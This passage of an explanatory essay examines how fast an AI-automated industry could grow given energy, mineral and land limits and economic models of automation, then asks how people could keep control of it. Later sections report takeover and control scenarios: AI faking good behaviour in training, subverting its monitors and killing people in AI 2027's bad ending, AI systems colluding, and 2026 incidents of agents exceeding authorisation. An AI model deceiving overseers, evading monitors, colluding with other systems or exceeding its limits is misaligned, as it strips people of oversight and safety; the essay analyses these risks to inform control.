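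Even this is optimistic, because people would keep burning oil for other purposes during the expansion. Binder estimates that doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels in total. If each further addition of the same size used as much, the oil would run out when the economy was 2.5 to 3 times its present size, or after about one and a half doublings.

Gas would last longer. A tenfold expansion would use about 675 trillion of the remaining 790 trillion cubic metres. Coal could supply a much larger economy, and companies already make liquid fuel from it, so industry could do without oil wells. Climate damage is therefore a stronger reason to stop burning fossil fuels than running out of them. Stopping would slow growth, at least with solar farms like today's.

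### Ores

Reserves are known deposits that can be mined profitably now. Resources also include deposits that are too poor or too deep to mine profitably today, and some estimates add deposits that geologists expect to exist but haven't found. Reserves tend to grow when prices rise or mining methods improve, so an industry could use up today's reserves and still have metal to mine.

As ores get poorer, Binder expects the mining capital needed per tonne to double or triple for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings of the economy, and to rise by about half for iron. This lowers his near-continuous growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. The effect is small because mining is a small part of the supply chain for new capital, and most of the metal that industry needs is steel. The richest iron ores contain only about twice as much iron as the poorest, so using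 poor ones isn't much more expensive.

Copper is a harder case because its ore is getting poorer. Miners in 1900 dug ore that was about 2% copper, and today's ore averages about 0.5%. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, ore would average 0.15% copper and each tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining capital as now. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms mostly sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. His estimates for metals stop at a tenfold economy, or 3.3 doublings, so they are weak evidence about the fifth or eighth doubling.

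He analyzes the materials for his solar power system in more detail, assuming it includes a 1,000 km power line and batteries. Based on his figures, the table below shows how much power the system could supply before building it used up the world's present reserves of each element.

| Element | Power when reserves run out | Doublings from 19 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 61 terawatts | 1.7 |
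| Iodine | 69 terawatts | 1.9 |
| Tin | 480 terawatts | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 540 terawatts | 4.8 |
| Copper | 1,110 terawatts | 5.9 |

The light-absorbing layers contain caesium and iodine. Seawater holds far more iodine than anyone would need, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder thinks designers could probably avoid caesium. He says that copper would become a problem only after panels covered most of the land, but the 1.5 billion tonnes of copper resources he lists would run out when they covered 28% of it. His claim holds only if miners also find and extract the 5 to 6 billion tonnes in the most generous estimates.

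The table also leaves out every other use of these metals and counts only one set of equipment. The system lasts only a year, so every year industry would have to recycle nearly all the metal or mine new metal to replace it.

### Can industry use something else?

Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages of raw materials have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or got better at mining. They add that the human body is a capable machine made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, and that robots could eventually be made of similar materials, which would leave energy as the real limit. Abbot and Malani also find from historical data that people can switch away from resources that become scarce.

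Aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, could replace copper in cables and motors. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which would be acceptable in most factories.

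Some metals are harder to replace. One of Binder's readers calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. That is believable, because gold makes up only a few parts per billion of the crust, so one gram would take hundreds of tonnes of rock. The reader accepted that people would use less as the price rose, but noted that gold is fairly important in electronics. Most new gold goes into jewellery and investments, though, so industry could grow a good deal by outbidding those buyers.

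Iridium is even scarcer. Miners produce only 7 or 8 tonnes a year. One type of equipment for making hydrogen depends on it, but another type works without it. Ordinary iron-based magnets can likewise replace rare-earth ones in motors, but they store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so the motors would be bulkier.

These examples make it unlikely that any one element would stop growth permanently, but shortages could still delay it. Three doublings take about 70 years at 3% growth but only three years at one doubling a year, so engineers would have much less time to redesign motors, cables and electronics. AI might design substitutes quickly, but somebody would still have to test them and rebuild the factories.

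### Limits that people might choose

People may well want to stop expanding the industry long before they reach physical limits. Solar film on 1% of the world's land would supply about 60 terawatts, enough for less than two doublings of today's energy use. Film on 10% would supply about 600 terawatts, enough for about five doublings. Farming already takes up about a third of the land, so covering even 10% would mean losing large areas of desert, grassland or farmland.

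Setting aside 90% of the land would reduce industry's maximum size by only 3.3 doublings. But if industry doubled every year and nobody enforced the limit, it would grow from 10% of the land to all of it in a little over three years.

Fresh water would be more a political limit than a physical one. Industry now takes very roughly 700 cubic kilometres a year, while rain and snow supply rivers and aquifers with about 40,000. If water use grew in proportion to industry, industry would need all of that supply after six doublings. Desalinating seawater to produce that much, at 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, would take about 15 terawatts, just over 1% of the energy industry would be using by then. But the owners of a riverside plant might still prefer to drain the river if nobody made them pay for desalination.

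Mining would do more damage as ores became poorer. Today's copper production requires about 5 billion tonnes of ore a year. Producing ten times as much from ore containing 0.15% copper would require about 150 billion tonnes a year, which miners would have to dig up, crush and dump. This is physically possible, and Binder's calculations suggest it would barely slow growth, so people living near the mines couldn't count on rising costs to protect them.

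### The limits in doublings

This table shows how long industry would take to reach each limit at a constant doubling time. The oil and copper rows are based on doublings of the world's economy, and the others on doublings of energy use from 19 terawatts. The times leave out the slow build-up at the start. Nobody has shown that industry as a whole could double every two months.

| Limit | Doublings | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year | Doubling every two months |
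|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable oil runs out | 1.5 | 3 years | 1.5 years | 3 months |
| Solar film covers 1% of land | 1.7 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 3 months |
| Caesium and iodine reserves run out | 1.7–1.9 | 3–4 years | about 2 years | 3–4 months |
| Copper ore falls to 0.15%, with no substitution | 3.3 | 7 years | 3.3 years | 7 months |
| Solar film covers 10% of land | 5 | 10 years | 5 years | 10 months |
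| Waste heat from fuels or fusion matches carbon dioxide's present effect | 6 | 12 years | 6 years | 12 months |
| Solar film covers all land | 8.3 | 17 years | 8.3 years | 17 months |
| Industry uses 5% of incoming sunlight | 9 | 18 years | 9 years | 18 months |
| Waste heat from fuels or fusion sets off a runaway greenhouse | 9.3–10.4 | 19–21 years | 9–10 years | 19–21 months |

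## Why might growth stay far slower than these estimates?

The estimates of a one-year doubling time assume that machines can do every task in industry. If people still had to do even a small share of the work, the supply of workers would eventually limit how fast industry could grow. The best reason to expect slow growth is that the last few tasks might take decades to automate. Slow adoption looks more likely to delay rapid growth than to prevent it, and weak demand would matter mainly after the first few doublings. Most economists expect growth to stay below 4% a year, but their forecasts don't assume full automation.

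### Weak links

If a restaurant buys an infinitely fast dishwasher, it still can't serve meals faster than its cooks can cook. Economists call a task like cooking a weak link. Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole US economy. In their model every task is essential, and firms give each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. In its simplest form, total output is

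Y = [Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, an infinite amount of one task still leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, a low value, which makes weak links matter a lot. With that value, an infinite supply of everything software now does would make the US less than 1% richer. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they value at a third of the economy, would add less than a fifth.

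Computers provide some of the best evidence for this view. Chips have become much more powerful since 2000, but the share of US business income that goes to computing has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. We would expect this if cheap computing is a poor substitute for everything else.

Jones and Tonetti project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines keep improving at the pace they have in American business since 1950. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that even their model produces explosive growth once machines can do everything.

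These numbers are uncertain because nobody keeps records of which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, a step they call "heroic". If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines in American business would have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Jones and Tonetti's projection for 2060 also changed, from output 19% above its old trend in the January version to income per person 13% above trend in the March version.

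### When one task in twenty still needs people

Binder replies that industry could grow a great deal before the remaining tasks held it back. Suppose production consists of 20 tasks with five workers on each, and machines take over 19 of the tasks. The 95 displaced workers can move to the last task, raising its workforce from five to 100. If machines expand the other tasks to match, output rises twentyfold, or 4.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years. Binder thinks that by then someone will probably have worked out how to automate the last task too.

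Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which 5% of tasks always need people, but their formula lets output rise only 3.6-fold because it doesn't let workers move to those tasks from automated ones. Erdil and Besiroglu let workers move and get an 89-fold rise in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides. Their figure is higher than Binder's twentyfold because they assume that plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work.

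| If 5% of tasks still need people | How far output can rise | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Workers stay where they are (Jones and Tonetti, σ = 0.3) | 3.6-fold | 1.9 |
| Workers move, with tasks in fixed proportions (Binder) | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Workers move, with some substitution (Erdil and Besiroglu, σ = 1/3) | 89-fold | 6.5 |

When Jones and Tonetti model growth over time, they do let workers move into the remaining tasks, which is consistent with Binder's reasoning. Whether twentyfold is realistic depends on what the last tasks are. Most people could learn to sort scrap in a few weeks, but most former accountants couldn't quickly learn to rewire a smelter, even with an AI coaching them.

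The main disagreement is about how quickly the last tasks will be automated. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, machines initially automate 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and in the faster case 4%. If those rates never changed, automating 95% of the tasks people do now would take about 175 years in the slower case and 75 in the faster one. The rates do rise in the model, but growth stays modest for decades because automation starts so slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that the large gains won't come until machines do the vast majority of the "weak link" tasks that limit output.

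Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to weak links. That seems only half right, because people who accept weak links can still expect very fast growth if they think automation will come early. For this reason, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the last tasks would be the most valuable to automate. Even if machines took over 1% of today's human tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast near the end.

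Past rates of automation are a reasonable guide if AI is one more step in that long process. They are a much weaker guide if AI could learn any job a person can do, because no earlier machine could do that.

### Robots that work well enough

Some of the last tasks to be automated will probably be physical. Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, tend to be hard for machines. Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in general-purpose robotics one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth, though they think it is unlikely to prevent such growth.

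Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Yaskawa's robots now rarely make mistakes fastening screws, but that is one task in a factory designed around robots. Factories are still only testing humanoids. One of Carl Feynman's critics described machining robots and said the better ones could run unattended for six hours or more.

Even if robots needed human help only once every six hours, millions of them would need a large staff. Suppose each needs ten minutes of help every six hours. One person can then look after 36 robots, so ten million robots would need about 280,000 people working at any moment. A billion would need 28 million, or over 100 million employees to cover every shift. If robots became ten times as reliable, the same staff could look after ten times as many, but the number of robots would grow that much in only 3.3 doublings. Reliability would therefore have to keep improving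 for as long as industry kept growing.

Safety certification could also slow the early stages. The usual emergency stop cuts a machine's power, which works for an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. Factories can avoid this by using wheeled robots or keeping people out. This is harder at first, when people and robots have to share the factories that make the first large batches of robots.

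Binder argues that robot bodies are already good enough but lack a competent controller. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Robot hands are already better than that, so Binder expects an AI with enough skill and patience to manage with them.

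These examples are strong evidence that people can build good enough hands. They don't show that robots can work quickly and cheaply for months without help, because people mostly used remotely operated machines in places they couldn't go themselves and where they would accept slow work. Binder also says an AI that could do every remote job could operate a robot, since some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish when such an AI will exist. He says that today's systems aren't close and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

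Even if AI were capable, companies might not be able to trust it to do what they asked, and they would then keep people to check its work. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pessimistic case in which a quarter of all tasks stay with people and σ is one third. Output could still rise eightfold, or three doublings, before human labor limited it again. At one doubling a year, that would take three years.

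### Slow adoption and ordinary rules

Companies can take decades to make full use of a technology that already works. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a 10,000-fold increase in output wouldn't count as explosive growth if it took 80 years, because it would average only about 12% a year. They think automation could plausibly take at most 30 to 40 years once AI begins to affect the economy noticeably. Over that time, the same increase would mean growth of 26% to 36% a year, so on their own assumptions slow adoption could keep growth below 30%.

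Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. He notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. That speed isn't strong evidence about factories, because anyone can try a chatbot in a minute, while replacing a production line takes months and mistakes can be expensive.

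He similarly argues that if one US state bans the robots, investors will build in a neighboring state, and if one country bans them, its rivals will get the factories. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people kept smuggling out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left anyway. The government eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect restrictions on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

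A one-time delay only postpones growth, as Binder says, but a rule that delays every new factory would slow each doubling, because each generation of factories would have to wait. Ordinary planning permission could easily take two years. Even with that delay, industry would double every 1.4 years on Binder's figures, so permits would have to take far longer to bring growth near today's rate. Shortages of parts such as gearboxes would also slow growth in the early years.

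### Who would want so much?

If people remained in charge, it isn't obvious why they would want output to double every year. A family with one car might want a second, but it wouldn't want the 1,024 it would have after ten years of doubling.

Growth could slow if demand ran out, though most people are still poor and need much more than they have. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least 3.3 doublings, before counting luxuries such as custom-built mansions. But poor people's needs create demand only if they have money to spend. Full automation could take away their wages, so they would need to own some of the machines or receive a share of the owners' earnings. Otherwise, the owners might run out of things to buy much sooner.

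Another answer is that investing would earn extraordinarily high returns. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that in the standard model of saving, people never get rich enough to stop investing as long as η, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, stays below some fixed level. But if η kept rising fast enough as people got richer, growth could slow to a halt.

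A high but constant η could still slow growth a lot. With Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, which includes construction lags, and his assumed impatience, the doubling time is about two years if η is 1.5, seven years if it is 5, and fourteen if it is 10. The usual estimates of η, between 1 and 2, come from people with ordinary incomes. Nobody knows how much someone would value extra consumption after their income had risen a thousandfold.

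People might also keep investing about the same share of output as they do now. Jones and Tonetti assume that investment stays at 20% of output, the capital stock starts at 2.5 times yearly output, and 5% of it wears out each year. With those figures, capital grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If machines took over every job but got no more productive, output would also grow at only 3% a year. Rapid growth therefore requires the owners of the new factories to reinvest much more than people do today.

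Competition could make companies and countries reinvest most of their output, and Binder expects that it will. Military demand is especially hard to satisfy, because a country that wants more drones than its neighbour has to build more whenever the neighbour does. If industry doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would have four times its rival's production. Of the three answers, this one best explains why growth might continue after everyone is comfortable, but it fails if the rivals agree to stop.

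Even if people lost interest in more goods, physical industry could grow much faster than measured GDP (the money value of everything an economy produces). Trammell and Korinek suggest that people may still want other people to provide childcare, sport and religious services. As manufactured goods got cheaper, these services could make up most of what people spent, and GDP might grow slowly. They also describe a model in which machines reproduce without people but consumer services still need them. If capital's share in making those services is a third, consumption grows only a third as fast as the number of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively.

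### What economists forecast

Official forecasts and surveys of economists predict growth far slower than a doubling every year. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points. Binder criticizes Acemoglu for essentially assuming that AI would stay at its 2023 level for ten years. Neither estimate covers an economy in which machines do all the work, so neither shows how fast such an economy would grow.

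The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, according to beSpacific's summary of the results.

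The survey also asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance, and in that case their median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey. AI experts predicted 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

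The forecast of 3.5% growth is easier to understand if many tasks still need people. In the survey's scenario, AI can do "many" tasks, but growth could be far faster if it could do all of them, because the tasks left to people could limit total output. The survey therefore shows that economists doubt AI will transform growth by 2050 even if it improves quickly, but it doesn't show what they would expect after full automation.

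Sceptics also point to history. Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life, but income per person in the US kept growing at about 2% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that, given this record, most new technologies are unlikely to speed up growth. They reply that AI could be different because none of those inventions let the economy manufacture workers. Trammell and Korinek add that growth has sped up before, during the Industrial Revolution.

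### From possible to likely

Erdil and Besiroglu rate nine objections by how likely each is to prevent explosive growth, which they define as world output growing at least 30% a year. That is a doubling time of 2.6 years, longer than most of Binder's. They rate five objections "unlikely" to prevent it:

- regulation
- shortages of land, energy or capital
- slow automation
- AI that companies can't trust
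- official statistics that miss the growth

They rate the other four "very unlikely":

- research getting harder
- a preference for human-made goods
- the lack of a speed-up after past inventions
- physical limits

Several unlikely objections can add up to a serious doubt. If each of the nine had a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, and they were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of them did. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they aren't independent because, for example, an AI that was extremely good at solving problems would probably find ways around several of them at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. They also cite a 2021 report in which Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, tentatively gave a 30% chance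 of explosive growth this century if AI becomes advanced enough.

These probabilities are judgements, because input-output tables can't show whether anyone will automate the last tasks or choose to reinvest most of the output. Trammell and Korinek decline to give probabilities.

Both published figures are also conditional on sufficiently capable AI arriving. If someone thought there was a 60% chance of that this century, and that explosive growth couldn't happen without it, their overall probability of explosive growth would be about 30% using Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate and 18% using Davidson's. The probability that industry doubles every year would be lower still, since doubling is much faster than growth of 30% a year.

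## What would human control of such an industry consist of, and how could it be lost?

People control an industry to the extent that they know what it is building, decide what it builds, can stop it, and can replace whoever or whatever runs it. They could lose these abilities if the AI systems directing the factories pursued goals that people did not choose, or if a small group that no longer needed workers or soldiers used the industry to take control. They could also lose them slowly, as governments and companies stopped serving people they no longer depended on. People have some protection as long as the machines need them for repairs and supplies, because they can refuse to work.

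### Testing for control

Testing each ability that makes up human control is more informative than looking for a signature on an order, which doesn't prove that the signer is in control.

An independent team could test whether overseers know what is being built by searching for plants missing from the overseers' list. If the AI that runs the plants supplied the whole list, the overseers know only what it reports.

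Officials could test whether they decide what gets built by ordering something the AI wouldn't have chosen, such as moving a tenth of the steel from new factories to housing, and checking whether the houses get built. A long record of approvals is weaker evidence, because officials might have approved 10,000 plans in a row either because the plans were all good or because nobody was reading them.

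Stopping the industry is harder to test because the test itself can do harm. Overseers could test a shutdown at one plant without warning, using people and switches that don't rely on the AI's cooperation. But if the same industry supplied a country's food, electricity and medicine, a government couldn't shut all of it down without hurting its own citizens. Halting the construction of new plants while the old ones kept running would do much less harm, so overseers would want a separate way to do that.

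Overseers can replace the AI systems running a plant only if somebody else knows how to do the job. In the Asterisk discussion, the journalist Timothy B. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge isn't written down. If AI systems ran every plant for ten years, people might be just as helpless without them. Overseers could test whether replacement was still possible by handing a plant to a different AI system, or to human managers, for a month.

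Passing these tests once wouldn't be enough, since an industry that doubled every year would be eight times as large three years later.

The answers also depend on whose control is in question. A company's owner might pass every test while the people living next to the plant can't find out what it makes. A government might be able to close the plant but not know enough to run it. Voters can replace the government, but if elections are four years apart, industry could grow sixteenfold between them.

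### Growth with people in charge

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gives an optimistic account of robots building robots in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He supposes that people make the first million humanoids "the old-fashioned way" and that these robots can then "operate the entire supply chain", from mines to trucks to factories. They would build more robots, chip plants and data centres, and the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear but thinks people will adapt and become much richer.

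His path to this future begins with solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to reliably pursue what its overseers intend. For him, this means AI acting towards "what we collectively really want". The next step is to make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". The essay doesn't explain how to do either. Cheap access to AI also wouldn't give people control of industry, since someone with an excellent AI adviser might still have no say in whether a neighbour builds a smelter.

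Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what the world might look like if everything goes right with AI. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes mostly about medicine, poverty and government rather than factories. He assumes that people have avoided the worst risks, including misaligned AI, so the essay is little help in judging how likely that is.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes the politics in more detail and has two endings. They offer it as a forecast, not a recommendation. In the hopeful ending, the US slows down and develops Safer-4, a superintelligent AI that does what its overseers ask. Robots and factories multiply through 2028. Tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, and politicians are generous to people who lose their jobs. By 2029, basic incomes and foreign aid have ended poverty.

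In this ending, very few people keep control. The AI is overseen by an unelected committee that includes the President and several of his allies. When Safer-4 negotiates with its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, it tells the White House about the actual deal, while the public and the Chinese government hear a cover story. The US election is fair because enough committee members vote to keep it fair. In 2030, the Chinese government's own AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress protests.

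All of this depends on Safer-4 being aligned. *AI 2027* says in an appendix that a developer can train an AI to follow a list of principles but can't check whether the training worked. The AI might be following the principles only for now, or only in familiar situations. In the same story, the Chinese government wrongly believes DeepCent-2 is loyal, which is a good reason not to take Safer-4's loyalty for granted.

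*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the same team at the AI Futures Project, recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Keeping control of AI therefore might not require slow growth, but most people would still lose whatever influence they get from having a job.

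### AI systems that pursue other ends

An AI that ran an industry would design plants, choose suppliers and schedule deliveries. It would probably also write the reports that people used to judge its work. Developers now rely on people to notice and penalise bad behaviour in AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this stops working once people can't follow what the AI is doing. They add that an AI whose goals differed from its developers' could behave well throughout training and wait until it was too powerful to correct. They cite early experiments in which language models appeared to fake good behaviour.

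Factories would give such an AI physical capabilities that it lacks inside a data centre. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to encounter this limit and then devote extensive resources to robotics, according to a summary by Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours.

In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, the US and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones in 2028 where AI plans everything and the usual rules don't apply. The AI directs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the American zones make a million robots a month. Officials still approve the major decisions, but they almost always accept the AI's advice, and it has subverted the systems that monitor it. Nothing visibly goes wrong, so people trust it more. In 2030, when the factories have filled the zones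 and people are in the way, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

A million robots a month by the end of 2028 seems too fast. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible for the end of 2030, even with a wartime surge in demand. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a forum post about the scenario, points out that almost nobody associated with the scenario seems to expect events to move that quickly. Whatever the dates, the danger depends on whether an AI would have lasting goals that differ from its overseers' and whether it could hide them.

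Using several AI systems from different developers might help, because one could expose another's misbehavior. This would fail if the systems gained more by cooperating, as they do in both endings of *AI 2027*. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control AI leads to extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. These are opinions about systems that nobody has built, so they are weak evidence about the actual probability.

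In several incidents in 2026, AI agents did things they weren't authorised to do, including breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents show that an AI won't necessarily stay within the limits it is given. An AI that had to meet a production target might similarly get round a limit on electricity use. The incidents don't show that AI wants to take over factories or could run them. Brian Jackson, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), said the Hugging Face incident wasn't proof that AI had become an independent intelligence. Factories are also slower to build and harder to hide than copies of a computer program, so people would have more time to notice a problem.

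### An industry that needs no workers or soldiers

If people solved alignment, AI would obey someone, and that could make it easier for a few people to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators now depend on supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can abandon them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but robots perfectly loyal to one person wouldn't, and a regime could keep them loyal by saving a copy of the AI and restoring it whenever necessary.

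An automated industry could equip this kind of army without relying on human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. They think a company at the technological frontier might even build an army from scratch. Someone could also take over an existing army, for instance an insider who had planted hidden instructions in the AI controlling it. Binder adds that a country with few people but a large automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous country without one.

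Any group that tried this would face serious obstacles. It would have to make the AI obey only the group, which is a difficult alignment problem. Its new army would start much smaller than existing ones. Its factories would need land, electricity and materials, which would be hard to hide. It would also depend at first on engineers and builders, any of whom might warn others.

Most of these obstacles would shrink as the industry grew. A head of government could also avoid several of them by openly ordering an automated army and then using it to stay in office. So it is very important to settle whom military robots obey before there are many of them. If they refused illegal orders from anyone, including the head of government, a coup would be much harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no single group could control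 them all.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without a rebellious AI or a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and also without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the US, wages equal about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%.

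If machines did the work, people would lose their wages and, without redistribution, have less to spend. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. Governments could intervene, but companies made rich by automation would lobby them not to. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures would reinforce each other. They also think aligning each individual AI wouldn't be enough to stop them, because even an obedient AI would add to the pressures if it helped its owner replace workers.

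Disempowerment can be relative, in which people stay comfortable but matter less and less, or absolute, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. As an example of the relative kind, suppose people consume 80% of output at first. If their consumption then grew by 10% a year while output doubled every year, after ten years they would consume 2.6 times as much as before, but only 0.2% of output. They could still be in control if they owned the rest and decided how to use it. Otherwise, they would depend on whoever did. Absolute disempowerment could follow if industry outbid people for land and energy, because some people might then be unable to afford food even if robots were cheap.

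Binder compares this with oil states, whose rulers get their money from oil instead of taxes and often ignore their people. He warns that full automation could make every state like an oil state. The comparison may understate the problem, because an oil state still needs soldiers, police and oil workers. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives probably matter. Binder says that none of this is inevitable and that the same machines can build houses and hospitals.

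In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without much opposition, and that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest movements and political conflict. This criticism is fair, especially for the early years. People who saw their influence shrinking would surely fight over it, and in those years strikes would still do damage and most people would still have savings and votes.

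It is less clear that they would win later. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments support them, partly because they vote. This suggests people can keep political power without economic power. But a vote counts only if the losers leave office. Today that depends partly on whether soldiers and officials would obey a leader who refused to go. If machines had replaced those soldiers and officials, it would depend on who commanded the machines.

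### How much human hands protect people

An AI that needs people to repair power lines can't kill them without eventually shutting itself down, and a ruler who needs people can't ignore them completely. The Asterisk discussion is therefore about "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI with enough robots, mines and factories to maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, thinks such an AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

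Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about how soon robots will be able to do the awkward jobs that remain. Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. He thinks these leftover tasks would add up because they are spread around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra expects companies to train AI on the most valuable tasks and thinks it could learn others by trial and error. She also thinks AI might go straight to nanotechnology.

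People would lose much of their leverage before AI became fully self-sufficient. Suppose robots need human help every six hours on average. If the helpers went on strike, nearly all the robots would stop within a day. If the robots needed help only once a year on average, a month-long strike would stop about 8% of them, and the owners might wait for the strike to end.

Human control also depends on how many people the machines need. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, too many for anyone to secretly force to cooperate. She worries that once AI needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. The rest of the public could not resist by refusing to work, because AI would no longer need their labor.

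Even a large workforce offers protection only if its members are willing to stop work. *Thoughts on AI 2027* questions the scenario's emphasis on humanoid robots, since billions of people can already follow instructions. An AI or a ruler could pay them well, and workers who each made one ordinary-looking part might not know what they were helping to build. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, people who have lost their jobs move to the special zones in large numbers for the high pay.

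Lee thinks AI could direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra wants someone to map everything that keeps AI running, from mines to chip plants, and track how many people it still needs. Otherwise, people might not find out that a strike no longer works until they try one.

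## Can human sign-off survive when it slows production?

Human sign-off means that a person must approve an automated process's next step before it happens. In an industry that doubled about once a year, it could probably survive if people approved designs and expansions rather than individual machine actions. If industry doubled every two months, approvals at today's pace would take up most of each two-month period, and anyone who skipped them would soon have a far bigger industry than those who kept them. Sign-off could also remain a formal requirement but stop working, because people who have to approve too many things stop checking them.

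### What each approval protects

An engineer who signs off a design change guards against a fault that every later copy would share. This matters more when machines build machines. If someone approved a faulty motor controller and the number of robots then doubled five times, 31 of every 32 robots would have the fault. One careful check before approval could prevent that, no matter how many robots were built afterwards.

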